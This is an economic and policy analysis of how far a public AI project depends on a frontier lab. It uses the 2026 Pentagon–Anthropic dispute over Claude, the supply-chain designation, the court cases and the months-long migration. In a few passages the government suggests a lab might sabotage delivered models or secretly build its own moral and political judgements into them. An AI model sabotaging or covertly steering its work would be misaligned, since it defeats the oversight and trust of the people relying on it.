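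New computing capacity takes time to bring online. One of the smaller arrangements Cape Fear Advisors lists is a 20-year lease on about 400 megawatts at a site in Kentucky, with delivery spread over 2027 and 2028. That is less than a tenth of the five gigawatts Belfield thinks a training run in 2030 could need. Morningstar's *Anthropic's IPO will be huge—and risky* distinguishes capacity a lab has contracted for from capacity that is powered, permitted and online. A project could sign with a new supplier quickly and then wait a year or two for usable computers.

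If the project left, the lab could return its computers to commercial work. In the second quarter of 2026, Anthropic spent $5.6 billion on computing and took in $11.6 billion in revenue, a little over two dollars for each dollar spent on computing. Extra computers might earn less than this average, but the figures still suggest that a lab short of capacity gives up a lot of business when it reserves computers for a government.

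Anthropic's spending commitments complicate this. Forlini put the company's future spending on computing and infrastructure at $542 billion to $567 billion. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, put it at roughly $800 billion based on the same filing. The company needs years of revenue from its machines to pay these bills. If it had signed some of the leases for the project, a sudden termination would leave it paying rent while it looked for other customers.

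### Know-how that nobody has written down

A lab's methods include choices about data, the order of training, and what to do when a run goes wrong. Some of this is in documents and code, but much of it is in the judgement of people who have watched many experiments fail. This knowledge, jhallard thinks, separates the leading labs from the rest.

A study by METR, a research organisation that measures AI abilities, shows how much labs value the part of their know-how that can be written down. Between August and October 2026, METR examined how far AI was speeding up research at Anthropic. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) states in its opening note that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. Anthropic's stated aim was to remove confidential information that "could accelerate other AI developers".

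A company has other reasons to keep such evidence private, so this does not prove that the redacted passages were valuable. But if Anthropic was right about them, some of the knowledge that matters can be written down, and a few pages can carry it from one lab to another. A public project could obtain some of this knowledge by requiring its contractor to keep good records. However, giving those records to a successor would help a direct competitor of the lab that wrote them. The lab could lose far more in its commercial business than the public contract is worth, so it would either refuse the condition or charge heavily for it.

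The project's best replacement for its contractor is another leading lab, which would have its own know-how. That lab could train a good model without learning the incumbent's methods, but it would need them to continue a half-finished run or explain why an existing model behaved strangely. A new public team would have to learn nearly everything, probably over years, while its competitors kept improving.

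The incumbent would keep its know-how after dismissal and use it on everything else it makes. It would also keep any general lessons it learned with the project's funding.

### Security accreditation

Accreditation is official permission to handle secret information or to run a system on a protected network. Governments generally have to approve the people, the building and the computer system, and approval of one lab's system does not transfer to another's. A successor that already works with secret material might need only a few months, while a commercial lab with no approvals could easily need more than a year, especially if it had to vet hundreds of researchers of many nationalities.

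Security clearances and accreditation are the only assets on the list whose supply governments control. Governments can save time by vetting a rival's staff before they need them or approving a temporary system, but they cannot produce a team of researchers by working faster. An international project would have more trouble, because each member might insist on its own checks. The Pentagon's move away from Anthropic's models is a useful test of how long accreditation and migration take when officials are in a hurry.

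Some security spending also makes the lab more dependent on the project. Existing approvals may help it win work from other agencies, but most commercial customers would not pay for windowless rooms and intrusive vetting. If a lab had rebuilt its offices and slowed its research to meet the project's standards, that investment would be worth much less without the project. The lab might be more anxious to keep the contract, although it might also welcome a return to its old way of working.

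### Why the project can be trapped when the lab is not

The fundamental transformation leaves both parties dependent on each other, like the mine and the plant. Williamson worried less about general-purpose equipment, because the firm that loses a contract can use it for other work and the winner can easily get similar equipment.

A public project can be locked in to a frontier AI lab even when the lab is not locked in to the project. The lab can use its chips and general-purpose weights for other customers, so they are not specific assets in Williamson's sense. But the project cannot easily get an equivalent combination of chips, staff and working software when it needs one, because these are scarce and take time to assemble.

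In the earlier invented example, a lab that could earn 20 elsewhere would refuse unpaid security work costing 25. Suppose its other business has grown until the same staff and computers could earn a profit of 50 there. An equal split of the remaining gain now puts the price at 115, and the lab makes 55 from the project, only 5 more than it could earn elsewhere. It would do better to refuse even an unpaid safety measure costing 10.

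Some assets bind both sides. These include:

- **Tuning**, which is further training that fits a general model to the project's data and tasks.
- **Code** that connects the model to the project's own systems.
- **Safety evidence**, meaning test results, incident records and the arguments for trusting a particular model with a particular job.

If the project leaves, it must pay for much of the tuning and testing again, because a test of one model does not establish that a different one is safe. The lab cannot sell this work to anyone else either, which makes it similar to the boiler designed for a particular mine's coal. But the lab's loss may be small. If the project has already paid for the work, the lab loses only the profit it expected from using it later.

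A very large project would reduce the imbalance. If the lab built several gigawatts of capacity for one government, it might have no other customer who could take all of it at a good price. This would be a dedicated asset, like the mine that expands for a single utility. The lab would then have a strong reason to keep the contract, though how strong would depend on the market. While computing is short, the lab should be able to find users for even a huge cluster, but in a glut it would be paying for idle machines. Mowshowitz counted $131 billion of cash at Anthropic in October 2026, so a lab of that size could probably survive some months of lost income while it looked for other work.

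If several labs are nearly equal, each should want to win the project from its rival, and this competition should protect a project that is buying access to models, even when the incumbent has plenty of other customers. Competition gives less protection for development work, because the rivals' staff and computers are also busy with profitable commercial work. A rival would have to give up that work or wait for new capacity, and it would charge for doing so, which would let the incumbent charge more too.

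### When AI does part of the research

So far, researchers have been the asset that nobody can own. AI that does research could change this, because the work would move from people to model weights and computers, which can be owned.

METR estimated that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. It based the estimate on about 15 interviews and internal data about test scores, computing power, staffing and AI use. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that METR measured a rate 1.9 times the earlier one (95 per cent confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). METR guessed that AI was responsible for perhaps 80 per cent of the current acceleration. *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) converts this into a speed-up of about 1.7 times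 from AI alone.

The figure is uncertain. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that it ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 depending on how the benchmarks are analysed, and drops to 1.4 when models from other labs are included. METR suggests this drop may occur because Anthropic's earlier scores were too low, which would exaggerate its recent progress, or because other labs tune their models more closely to the tests. Much of the evidence also comes from tasks with clear answers, which research often lacks.

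Other evidence is mixed. In October 2026, Google DeepMind reported no significant speed-up in its own progress, and about 88 per cent of its code changes still needed a human to steer or contribute, according to Decrypt's *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet* (2026). By the end of November, its chief was describing models that help to improve themselves, according to Morris's report on a Financial Times interview, *«ديب مايند»: نماذجنا للذكاء الاصطناعي تطور نفسها* (2026). Epoch AI tested six models on 11 realistic tasks from its own work, such as drafting short research articles. Asked whether AI could automate the organisation, Mantell and Stewart answered "not yet".

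Others read METR's result as a sign of much faster change. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, believes that Anthropic has already passed its own threshold for dramatic acceleration, which requires progress at twice the fastest sustained rate from before AI contributed much. Anthropic says in its prospectus only that it "may imminently meet" the threshold. Lifland and colleagues now expect that by some point in 2027 a company would rather dismiss all its human researchers than give up its AI ones, unless someone deliberately slows development. This forecast relies partly on METR's uncertain estimate. Still, Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, stresses that METR saw no bottleneck that would stop the acceleration.

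A project that dismisses its lab may lose access to the lab's models as well as its staff. The project's own engineers, evaluators and subcontractors may all be using those models, and would then have to change tools just when they had to move the project's work. A rival lab would bring its own models, which should reduce the disruption and could help to rewrite code and repeat tests. A new public team would have no such models unless it could buy them from another lab or use an open-weight one.

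In the longer run, automation would weaken Hart and Moore's problem for whoever held the weights. Researchers can quit and take their knowledge to a company like Microsoft, but whoever holds a model's weights can keep using it. If models did most of the research, a project with the weights and enough computers could keep most of its workforce after dismissing the lab. A project that had left both with the lab would depend on the lab even more than before, because it could no longer rebuild the workforce by hiring people.

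A project also loses more from delay when progress is faster. During a six-month handover, it loses six months of progress at the old pace. If progress is twice as fast, it loses the equivalent of twelve months, and if progress is 1.3 times as fast, a rate METR would not find surprising, it loses nearly eight. In the invented example, doubling the cost of delay from 25 to 50 would raise the most the incumbent could charge from 120 to 145.

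Not every delay would grow in this way. If all the leading labs speed up together, a rival needs less time to reach the incumbent's present level, and AI should shorten much of the technical work of moving. Vetting people, settling lawsuits and connecting new power supplies will probably not speed up as much, so they would account for most of the delay in changing contractors. If only the incumbent speeds up, the project is in more trouble because the gap between the incumbent and its rivals widens every month. We can't tell from METR's report which of these is happening, because METR examined only one company closely.

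A project that relies on dismissal to enforce safety would most want power over a lab when the lab's models had begun to improve their successors quickly. That is also when each month without a working contractor would set the project back most.

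## What happened when the Pentagon dropped an AI lab it depended on?

In 2026 the US Department of Defense stopped using Anthropic's model, Claude, after a dispute over what the military could do with it. Claude had been the first frontier model on the department's classified networks, and officials had no replacement ready. The removal took a little over seven months, during which American forces used Claude in operations against Iran. This is the closest existing test of whether a government can drop a frontier lab it relies on.

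### How the Pentagon came to depend on Claude

The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) sets out the undisputed history. Defence and intelligence agencies began using Claude in 2024. The Pentagon gave Anthropic a top-secret facility clearance after 18 months of vetting, and from March 2025 it used special versions of the model, called Claude Gov, on the platforms of Anthropic's business partners. In July 2025 the Pentagon awarded Anthropic a two-year agreement worth up to $200 million. Anthropic said that, apart from the argument over restrictions, its government customers had only ever praised Claude's performance.

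Two of those partners were the data-analysis company Palantir and Amazon's cloud business. Vincent (2026) reported in DefenseScoop in October that working with them got Claude onto classified networks before any other frontier model.

Other companies then built on Claude. Palantir's Maven Smart System analyses intelligence and helps to select targets. *Pentagon designates Anthropic a supply chain risk*, an ARY News article citing Reuters, noted that Maven used several prompts and workflows that developers had built with Claude. A successor has to redo this kind of work. To replace Claude, the Pentagon also needed help from Palantir, which had built it into Maven.

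### The argument over "all lawful uses"

Anthropic's terms for the Pentagon had always prohibited using Claude for mass surveillance of Americans or lethal autonomous warfare. In autumn 2025 the two sides discussed adding Claude to GenAI.mil, a Pentagon portal that offers AI models for unclassified work. The department asked Anthropic to drop every restriction and permit "all lawful uses". Anthropic agreed to drop most of them but kept the bans on mass surveillance and autonomous warfare. On 9 January 2026 the defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, instructed officials to put wording similar to "all lawful uses" into every contract for AI services.

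The Pentagon held that the law and the military chain of command should decide how the armed forces use a tool they have bought. A senior official told Axios that the two prohibitions left a large grey area, and that it was unworkable to negotiate individual cases with a supplier or to have Claude unexpectedly block a task (*Pentagon threatens to cut off Anthropic in AI safeguards dispute*, 2026).

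Anthropic held that Claude could not yet carry out lethal autonomous warfare reliably, and that AI enabled forms of surveillance that existing law did not anticipate. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, accepted that the Pentagon, not private companies, makes military decisions, and said Anthropic had never objected to a particular operation. He offered several times to help the Pentagon move to another supplier if it decided that Anthropic was the wrong one.

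Much of the dispute was about an incomplete contract. Nobody could list in advance every use that might count as mass surveillance, so someone would have to decide the doubtful cases. The Pentagon's wording would have let the Pentagon decide them, as long as the use was legal.

Each side could also think the other was changing the deal. The lab's restrictions had been in the terms from the beginning, and the Pentagon was asking for new terms. To the Pentagon, a supplier that had become hard to replace was now refusing conditions that Hegseth wanted in every AI contract.

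### From ultimatum to removal

In mid-February a senior official publicly conceded that leaving Anthropic would take time, telling Axios that the Pentagon might cut ties with the company but that "an orderly replacement" would have to come first.

Hegseth met Amodei on 24 February. According to the undisputed account in the district court's order, he praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities" and called Anthropic's concerns understandable, but said the Pentagon had many other vendors. He gave the company until 5 p.m. on 27 February to accept all lawful uses of Claude. If it refused, he would designate it a supply-chain risk and cut it off from the Pentagon, its contractors and other agencies. Or he might use the Defense Production Act, a law that lets the government direct private companies' output, to make Anthropic provide Claude without the restrictions.

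These threats contradict each other, because one would exclude Anthropic as a danger and the other would treat it as indispensable. The second suggests that Hegseth was not sure the Pentagon could do without Claude, or at least that he wanted a way to keep it.

Amodei refused publicly on 26 February. The next afternoon President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's products. Hegseth told the Pentagon to bar its contractors from any commercial activity with the company, as Bloomberg Government's *US Bars Anthropic Products From Agencies, Contractors* (2026) reported. He gave Anthropic six months to hand over its services to another provider. Within hours, OpenAI announced an agreement to put its models on the military's classified networks, according to Scientific American.

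The formal steps followed the announcements. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026) gives the dates from a later court opinion. Hegseth signed a determination on 3 March, and the Pentagon notified Anthropic the next day. On 6 March the department's chief information officer ordered staff to remove Anthropic's products within 180 days, which meant by 2 September. Officials could grant exemptions for uses that had no alternative.

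After the ban, the Pentagon kept pursuing a contract and told Anthropic that the two sides were "very close". Amodei and Emil Michael, the under secretary who led the talks for the Pentagon, exchanged emails until 4 March. According to Fortune (2026), Amodei described productive conversations about either continuing to supply Claude or arranging a smooth transition. Hegseth may still have hoped that carrying out the first part of his threat would produce a deal.

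Meanwhile, the military kept using Claude after the ban. *Pentagon Used Anthropic's Claude in Iran War Despite Federal Ban* (Ticong, 2026) relayed a CBS News report that American forces had used it in the conflict with Iran. Capital Brief, citing The Washington Post, reported that they used it through Maven, which was helping to identify and rank targets. In mid-March, the Pentagon's chief AI officer, Cameron Stanley, said it would take more than a month even to start moving off the Anthropic tools in use there (*Pentagon Moving to Replace Anthropic Amid AI Feud, Official Says*, Bloomberg Government, 2026).

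Anthropic's lawyers pointed out the contradiction in calling a product a security risk while requiring its maker to supply it for up to six more months. The difficulty of switching helps explain this. Officials had concluded that they wanted to stop using Claude eventually, but that losing it in the middle of a campaign would be worse than keeping it for a while.

### The lawsuits

After the Pentagon designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk under two different laws, the company went to two courts on 9 March. Judge Rita Lin of the federal district court in San Francisco ruled for Anthropic on one designation on 26 March, but the federal appeals court in Washington refused to suspend the other on 8 April. The appeals judges weighed "a relatively contained risk of financial harm" to one company against judicial interference in wartime purchasing, according to the Washington Examiner's *Anthropic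 loses bid to block Pentagon’s ‘supply chain risk’ designation*.

These two rulings made the penalty narrower than the one Hegseth had announced. As MeriTalk explained, Anthropic was barred from Pentagon contracts but could work for other agencies while the cases continued. Defence contractors could not use Claude in their work for the Pentagon but could use it for other work.

Lin gave her full decision on 27 August and found for Anthropic on nearly all its claims. The government had first argued that Anthropic might access its models after delivery and sabotage them. By the time of the ruling, it had conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other "black box" model. It argued instead that it had lost trust in Anthropic, partly because of the company's hostility in the press. Lin concluded that officials had violated the First Amendment by punishing Anthropic for criticising them, and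 had denied it a fair chance to respond. She also held that Hegseth had exceeded his powers under the first of the two laws.

On 25 September, the appeals court voted two to one for the opposite conclusion about the second law. According to Federal Times' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026), the majority found the designation reasonable and rejected the retaliation claim. Judge Gregory Katsas took seriously Hegseth's warning that "overly constrained AI models" might shut down unexpectedly and make important operations fail.

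On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case (Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse, *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*). A week later, 17 former senior officials of both parties supported the request and warned that the ruling would threaten every defence contractor. The request was still pending on 20 November, when Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, predicted that the full court would probably agree to rehear the case, citing three major cases since 2018 in which it had reversed rulings that favoured the executive.

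The lawsuits were mainly about the penalties officials added to try to make dismissal hurt more than the loss of a contract. Lin described the Pentagon as "undisputedly free" to choose another AI vendor, and most of the work had probably already moved by the time she ruled. The case therefore doesn't suggest that courts would make a public project with an ordinary termination clause keep a lab.

### How hard the move was

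The accounts of the move describe how many months it took but not what it cost. *The Pentagon Is Racing to Replace Anthropic's Claude* (Tech Times, 2026) reports that by early June the Pentagon was testing models from OpenAI, Google and xAI as replacements on classified systems. *Grok and ChatGPT join Gemini in Pentagon’s enterprise genAI portal* (Vincent, 2026) reports that OpenAI's ChatGPT and xAI's Grok did not join Google's Gemini on the unclassified portal until 31 August.

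The Pentagon missed its deadline. On 10 September Michael told reporters that about 90 per cent of the classified work had moved and that the rest would follow by the end of the month. *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October* (Vincent, 2026) does not report what the 90 per cent measured. The figure could be a share of systems, users or computing, and the remaining 10 per cent might include the uses that are hardest to replace.

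According to the South Korean outlet inews24, the BBC reported on 5 October that the Pentagon had stopped using Anthropic's products. The report came 220 days after Trump's order and about five weeks after the end-of-August target. inews24 attributed the delay to Claude's presence in several systems.

Accounts differ on when the military stopped using Claude in the systems that mattered most in combat. Michael said in September that all the work on Maven and with Palantir had moved "months ago". But the Taiwanese journalist 吳 (2026) reports in *不配合「所有合法用途」 美國防部「完全停用」Anthropic Claude AI工具* that several sources told the BBC the military was still using Claude in early October, including in operations against Iran. Both accounts could be true if the remaining use was outside Maven. Palantir may also have changed Maven's main model while some older workflows still used Claude, or one of the accounts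 may be wrong. The difference affects estimates of how hard it was to replace Claude. If Michael is right, the Pentagon replaced the model in its best-known targeting system within about six months, during a war. If Claude was still supporting the Iran operations in October, the most urgent work may have been among the last to move.

Opinions of the replacements also vary. Michael said the change had "been great" and that people using Maven liked the newer versions of ChatGPT a lot better than Claude and found Grok much faster than either. He is well placed to know, but he also led the failed negotiations, so he had good reason to present the move as a success. A former defence official told the BBC that such tools are not plug-and-play and that removing one after integrating it is painful.

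Another official, who spoke anonymously to Vincent, pays for Claude privately and can do in 20 minutes at home what takes four hours on government systems. This is weak evidence that the replacement models are worse, because the official blamed the portal, which could not build agents, work inside an email inbox or connect to other software. Claude might have been just as frustrating under the same restrictions.

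Michael also acknowledged that the Pentagon had been "solely reliant on one model", which he considered a mistake separate from the dispute. He pointed out that this would have been a problem even without the dispute if the model had fallen behind its rivals. The department now plans to use several models.

Security approval was less of an obstacle than Anthropic's history suggested. Anthropic's facility clearance took 18 months of vetting, but rivals' models were being tested on classified systems just over three months after the ban. The rivals may have started vetting earlier, and officials in a hurry may have given them priority. Either way, a government that wants to replace a lab quickly seems able to shorten security approval, at least for large companies it already deals with.

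### Why the Pentagon could carry out its threat

The Pentagon had a good outside option because several companies sold models of similar quality, and one of them signed an agreement on the day of the ban. Hegseth had told Amodei that the Pentagon had alternatives. He was right that other vendors were available, but wrong about how quickly his staff could switch to them.

The six-month phase-out also removed much of the cost of delay, because Claude stayed in use while its replacements were tested. In the invented example, a handover with no gap would eliminate the delay cost of 25 and lower the most the incumbent could charge from 120 to 95. So a notice period that requires the old contractor to keep working is valuable to a project, if the contractor can be relied on to honour it.

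The phase-out was safer for the Pentagon than it might be for a public project, because Anthropic was willing to help and could not have switched Claude off if it had refused. Amodei said that he did not want to deprive troops of important tools during major combat. The district court found that Anthropic had no back door into the models it had delivered to national security systems, could not see directly how the department used them and had no technical way to enforce its two prohibitions. Anthropic could still have withheld updates and support. A lab that runs a project's computers and holds the only copy of the weights could stop work on the day it was dismissed, and the project would have to go to court to get the work restarted.

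Political feeling also helped, since officials who wanted to punish Anthropic may have accepted losses that a more detached buyer would have avoided. Other parts of the government were less committed to dropping the company. Curi (2026), in *Top Pentagon official reaffirms Anthropic blacklist despite Lutnick comments*, reported in early September that the administration was not fully united on Anthropic after comments by Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary. Lin noted that the government was still discussing work with the company on its newer model, Mythos. A lab facing dismissal by one agency may therefore hope that others will want to keep it, and a contractor to an international project would have more reason to hope so because many governments would be members.

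### Why the threat did not change Anthropic's conduct

The contract was worth only a small share of Anthropic's revenue, and that share shrank as the company grew. Spread evenly over two years, the $200 million ceiling comes to $25 million a quarter. Anthropic's revenue was $1.4 billion in the third quarter of 2025, when the agreement began, and $17 billion in the third quarter of 2026, according to a securities filing that November. The contract's maximum share of revenue therefore fell from about 1.8 per cent to about 0.15 per cent in a year.

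These figures may understate what the Pentagon's business was worth, because Anthropic may also have earned money from contractors that built Claude into their own products, and its work on classified networks may have impressed other customers. Even so, Anthropic was large enough to lose the contract without much financial harm, so the threat to end it was probably a weak sanction by itself.

The supply-chain designation was a much heavier penalty. Anthropic told the courts in March that it might lose contracts worth hundreds of millions or even billions of dollars. By September it said the designation had cost it billions in business and damaged its reputation shortly before its public share sale. These claims come from a company seeking relief in court, and its revenue grew enormously over the same period, though it might have grown faster without the ban.

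Anthropic still did not give up its two restrictions. The Pentagon's threat was credible, since officials carried it out, but it failed because the company preferred the penalty to meeting the demand. Its stated reason was that dropping the restrictions would undermine the purpose for which it was founded. A simple comparison of a demand's cost with the lost profit leaves out such non-financial reasons, and a lab with strong convictions can be much harder to move than one would expect from its accounts.

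A public project would more often ask its lab to take greater care. Few labs would refuse extra security or testing as a matter of principle, so the project might meet less resistance than the Pentagon did. But it could meet more if the government pressed the lab to work faster or drop a safeguard, and the lab's staff might object as well as its managers.

In March, employees of two of the replacement companies, OpenAI and Google, filed a brief in a personal capacity supporting Anthropic. Scientific American reported that OpenAI first accepted the Pentagon's demand for operational flexibility, then hastily added guardrails on surveillance after its chief executive, Sam Altman, came under heavy pressure, partly from inside the company. Dismissing Anthropic had not entirely freed the Pentagon from the objection. Few researchers can build frontier models, and many of them share similar concerns,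 so a public project that dismisses its lab over a principle may face the same objection at the next one.

### How a public project would differ

The Pentagon was replacing a finished product, and rivals sold similar ones. It could try ChatGPT, Gemini and Grok on its own tasks before giving up Claude, and their makers did not need to understand how Anthropic had trained its model. Getting access to another model takes days, but adapting work to it takes months. The episode fits this pattern, since OpenAI signed within hours but the Pentagon needed until October to finish moving.

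The Pentagon's whole programme did not depend on anything Anthropic was building. Anthropic had adapted Claude for national security customers, but it would have developed Claude without them, and its researchers and most of its computers were serving other customers. If a public project had hired Anthropic to build its next model, it would have needed a replacement contractor with free researchers, a very large computing cluster and a way to continue the work or restart it. The Pentagon's replacements did not have to provide any of these.

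The Pentagon's agreement was also worth at most $100 million a year, so Anthropic's refusal is weak evidence of how a lab would respond to losing a contract on the scale Belfield describes.

The seven months are best treated as a rough minimum for a project that has built one lab's model into important systems, has several good substitutes and has not prepared to switch. Preparation could shorten that time, and AI may already be speeding up the software work. Replacing the developer of an unfinished model would probably take longer. The Pentagon still had a working model when it dismissed Anthropic, but a project that dismissed its lab halfway through a training run might have only a partly trained model that nobody else knew how to finish.

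## Can a government exploit the lab's dependence instead?

The Pentagon needed months to replace Claude, but it could do things to Anthropic that no ordinary customer could, such as telling every defence contractor to stop dealing with the company. Either side can attempt hold-up, as Crocker and Masten point out, but a government buyer can also change the rules the seller works under.

### The obsolescing bargain

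The economist Raymond Vernon described the government's side of this problem in *Sovereignty at Bay* (1971), a book about multinational companies. His model, the obsolescing bargain, is the best-known model of relations between such companies and the countries where they invest, according to Eden, Lenway and Schuler (2004) in *From the Obsolescing Bargain to the Political Bargaining Model*. A government that wants a copper mine has to offer good terms at first, because the company could go elsewhere. Once the company has invested, it cannot take the mine away, so the government can impose conditions that the company would have refused at the start.

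Suppose the lab in the invented example spends 40 of its total cost of 60 on a facility for the project and 20 on running it, and the government has promised to pay 90. Once the lab has spent the 40, it will keep working at any price that covers the 20 plus whatever the facility could earn elsewhere. If the facility could earn 10 elsewhere, the government can cut the price to 30. The lab then loses 30 on the whole contract, but it would lose the same amount by leaving.

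A government can use its ordinary powers to take its partner's quasi-rent, which Spiller (2008) calls governmental opportunism in *An Institutional Theory of Public Contracts*. In February 2007, Venezuela decreed that its state oil company would take control of projects in which private companies held the majority and had invested billions of dollars. Spiller suspects that the government would have left the projects alone if the price of oil had not risen so much from 2002. Argentina, Bolivia and Ecuador took similar steps, which he reads as a sign of opportunism more than ideology. A lab might face the same danger when it succeeds, because a government would be more tempted to take a model that had suddenly become far more valuable.

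Governments can also exploit a company's dependence less openly. In 1995 the Argentine province of Tucumán granted a private company a concession to run its water and sewerage. The provincial government then tried to force prices below what the rules allowed. According to Spiller, it used regulatory decisions, decrees, legislation, press releases and letters from the ombudsman. When the company tried to withdraw, the province terminated the concession in 1997. Spiller thinks the case is probably extreme, but it also shows how slow remedies can be, since an arbitration panel did not give its award until August 2007.

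### Why a government might limit its own power

Companies can foresee this treatment. In *The Institutional Foundations of Regulatory Commitment*, Levy and Spiller (1994) compared telephone regulation in Argentina, Chile, Jamaica, the Philippines and the United Kingdom. They found that many systems could work, provided something restrained officials from acting arbitrarily. Without that restraint, companies would not make long-term investments, and public ownership was sometimes the only feasible arrangement. Five case studies cannot show how much investment a particular safeguard brings in, but the result makes sense, because a lab that expects the government to cut the price to 30 will not spend 60.

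Independent courts can restrain a government, as can a political system in which no single person controls both the executive and the legislature. Spiller uses these restraints to explain why countries regulate utilities differently. Britain has a centralised government but a long tradition of independent judges, so it relies on concession contracts that courts will uphold. The United States divides power among more institutions and relies on courts to review how regulators reach their decisions.

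A government can therefore gain by giving up some of its power. In *Fragile Commitments And The Regulatory Process*, Blackmon and Zeckhauser modelled a regulator and a utility that has made an irreversible investment. They found that even a regulator who cares only about consumers does better by committing to repay the investors. A public AI project that did not care about its lab's profits would likewise have a selfish reason to promise fair treatment and to make the promise hard to break.

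### How exposed a frontier lab is

A data centre gives its host government leverage over the owner, who could remove the chips, with some trouble, but not the building, the power supply or the local permits. However, the lab often isn't the owner. Anthropic rents most of its computing power, so a government that interfered with a site would also hurt the landlord.

The lab's spending commitments still leave it exposed. Fortune reported that Anthropic's securities filing of November 2026 disclosed about $895 billion in future commitments, mostly for computing and infrastructure. That is about 13 years of revenue at the rate of the third quarter of 2026, though this overstates the burden because the payments are spread over many years and revenue has been growing very fast. Unlike the cost of a mine that has already been built, this money has not yet been spent, and the lab may be able to cancel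 some of the commitments. But the lab needs steady sales to meet commitments of this size, so anyone who can interrupt those sales has power over it.

The project could interrupt only its own purchases, but a state can also interfere with the lab's other customers. In the earlier example, a lab that made 40 from the project and could earn 20 elsewhere would refuse unpaid security work costing 25, because dismissal would cost it only 20. If the state blacklisted the lab and cut its outside earnings to 5, dismissal would cost it 35, so the threat of dismissal should be enough to make it do the work.

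Other assets fit Vernon's model less well. A lab can copy its weights to another country, if its home government allows it, and its researchers can resign. A leading model can also lose its place within weeks, whereas a copper mine may produce for decades, so a government that seized a model would soon need the researchers' help to build the next one.

Frequent reinvestment also gives the government a reason to treat the lab fairly. Under Belfield's plan to buy new chips and train again every year or two, a partnership that cheated its lab would soon need more work from it. This incentive would weaken if officials came to believe that the next model would decide the race, because they would then have less to lose by exploiting the lab once.

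### What officials threatened and what they used

The 2026 dispute shows how many of these powers a government might try to use. The table lists the main measures that officials threatened or took against Anthropic, along with export controls, which they could have considered.

| State power | Threatened? | Used? |
|---|---|---|
| Compulsory supply under the Defense Production Act | Yes | No |
| Ban on all federal agencies using the company's products | Yes | Yes, until a court blocked it |
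| Exclusion from Pentagon work as a supply-chain risk | Yes | Yes, under two laws, one of which an appeals court upheld |
| Ban on defence contractors doing any business with the company | Yes | Announced, then blocked |
| Civil and criminal penalties for not helping with the handover | Yes | No |
| Export controls | Apparently not | No |

Judge Lin, of the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, described the measures as an exercise of "sovereign power, not contractual power". American courts give officials extra latitude when they act like any other customer, for instance by ending a contract or refusing to award one. Lin held that this latitude did not apply here, but added that the government would have lost even if it had. Former national security officials made a similar distinction in an earlier brief quoted by the Society for the Rule of Law. They accepted that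 the Pentagon could refuse to contract with Anthropic, but argued that the Constitution forbids the government from threatening punishment to force compliance.

The harm spread beyond Anthropic's contract with the Pentagon. According to Lin's order, more than a hundred business customers told Anthropic they were worried about being associated with it. One partner switched to a competing model for its work with the US Food and Drug Administration, a civilian agency. Anthropic estimated that, if all the measures stood, it would lose 50 to 100 per cent of its revenue from defence contractors and other Pentagon-connected clients.

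Hegseth never issued a compulsory order under the Defense Production Act, so no court decided whether the law would have allowed one.

A public project might find compulsion most useful during a handover, to keep the old lab working until its successor was ready. President Trump threatened something like this when he warned Anthropic that he would use the "Full Power of the Presidency" if it did not help during the phase-out. But compulsion works better for running an existing system than for inventing a new one. Officials can tell whether a lab has supplied a copy of a model or kept a service running, but they would find it very hard to tell whether resentful researchers were doing their best work on the next model. The researchers could also leave.

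These powers can make dismissal more harmful to the lab or give the project more time before it has to manage without the lab, but they don't give the project another lab. A project without a good replacement would still harm itself by carrying out the threat.

### What the power costs

Spiller expects investors who fear a government to stay away or to demand compensation in advance. Four trade associations gave the appeals court a similar warning in April 2026. In TechNet's *Consent Amici Curiae Brief of Industry Trade Associations in Support of Petitioner* (2026), they predicted that technology companies would "rationally recalculate" whether supplying the government was worth the risk. Their members had already spent weeks studying social media posts and shifting official statements to work out whether they had to rebuild products that used Claude. After the government won in September,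 one of the four, CCIA, argued in *D.C. Circuit’s Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026) that the ruling widened the range of conduct that can count as a supply-chain risk, and so increased contractors' uncertainty.

The 17 former officials who asked for a rehearing in October made the broadest version of this argument. Vincent reports that they included Avril Haines, a former director of national intelligence, and two former national security advisers, Susan Rice and Jake Sullivan. They pointed out that Congress gave this appeals court exclusive jurisdiction over such designations, so its ruling governs how the Pentagon may treat every defence contractor in the country.

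The former officials argued that the security risk was a pretext, since the government announced the penalty on social media before it had prepared any formal justification. They saw the designation as retaliation and as a warning to other military contractors and AI companies. If the ruling stood, they wrote, this and future administrations could "punish any company that falls out of favor". Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026) quotes a similar claim from Anthropic's own rehearing request, that the ruling gives the defence secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors, even without evidence of hostility or bad motives.

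The Pentagon did not comment on the former officials' brief before Vincent's article appeared, so the government's answer has to be drawn from its earlier arguments. The government had backed away from its claim that Anthropic could sabotage models it had already delivered, but it still feared that the company might secretly build its own moral and political judgements into a model before delivery. Bot Mutiny reports that the appeals court's majority found "ample support" for the Pentagon's treatment of the continued use of Claude as a security risk. The same court had refused to suspend the designation in April, a decision that the acting attorney general, Todd Blanche, called "a resounding victory for military readiness", according to Fox News' *US military confirms use of ‘advanced AI tools’ in Iran conflict*.

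Joel Thayer of the America First Policy Institute, who filed a brief supporting the government, put the case more fully after Lin's ruling. In *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling*, Thayer (2026) accepts that a company may criticise the government and refuse its business. But he argues that Lin gave too little weight to the uncertainty armed forces face when the supplier of a critical AI system keeps control over some lawful uses of it.

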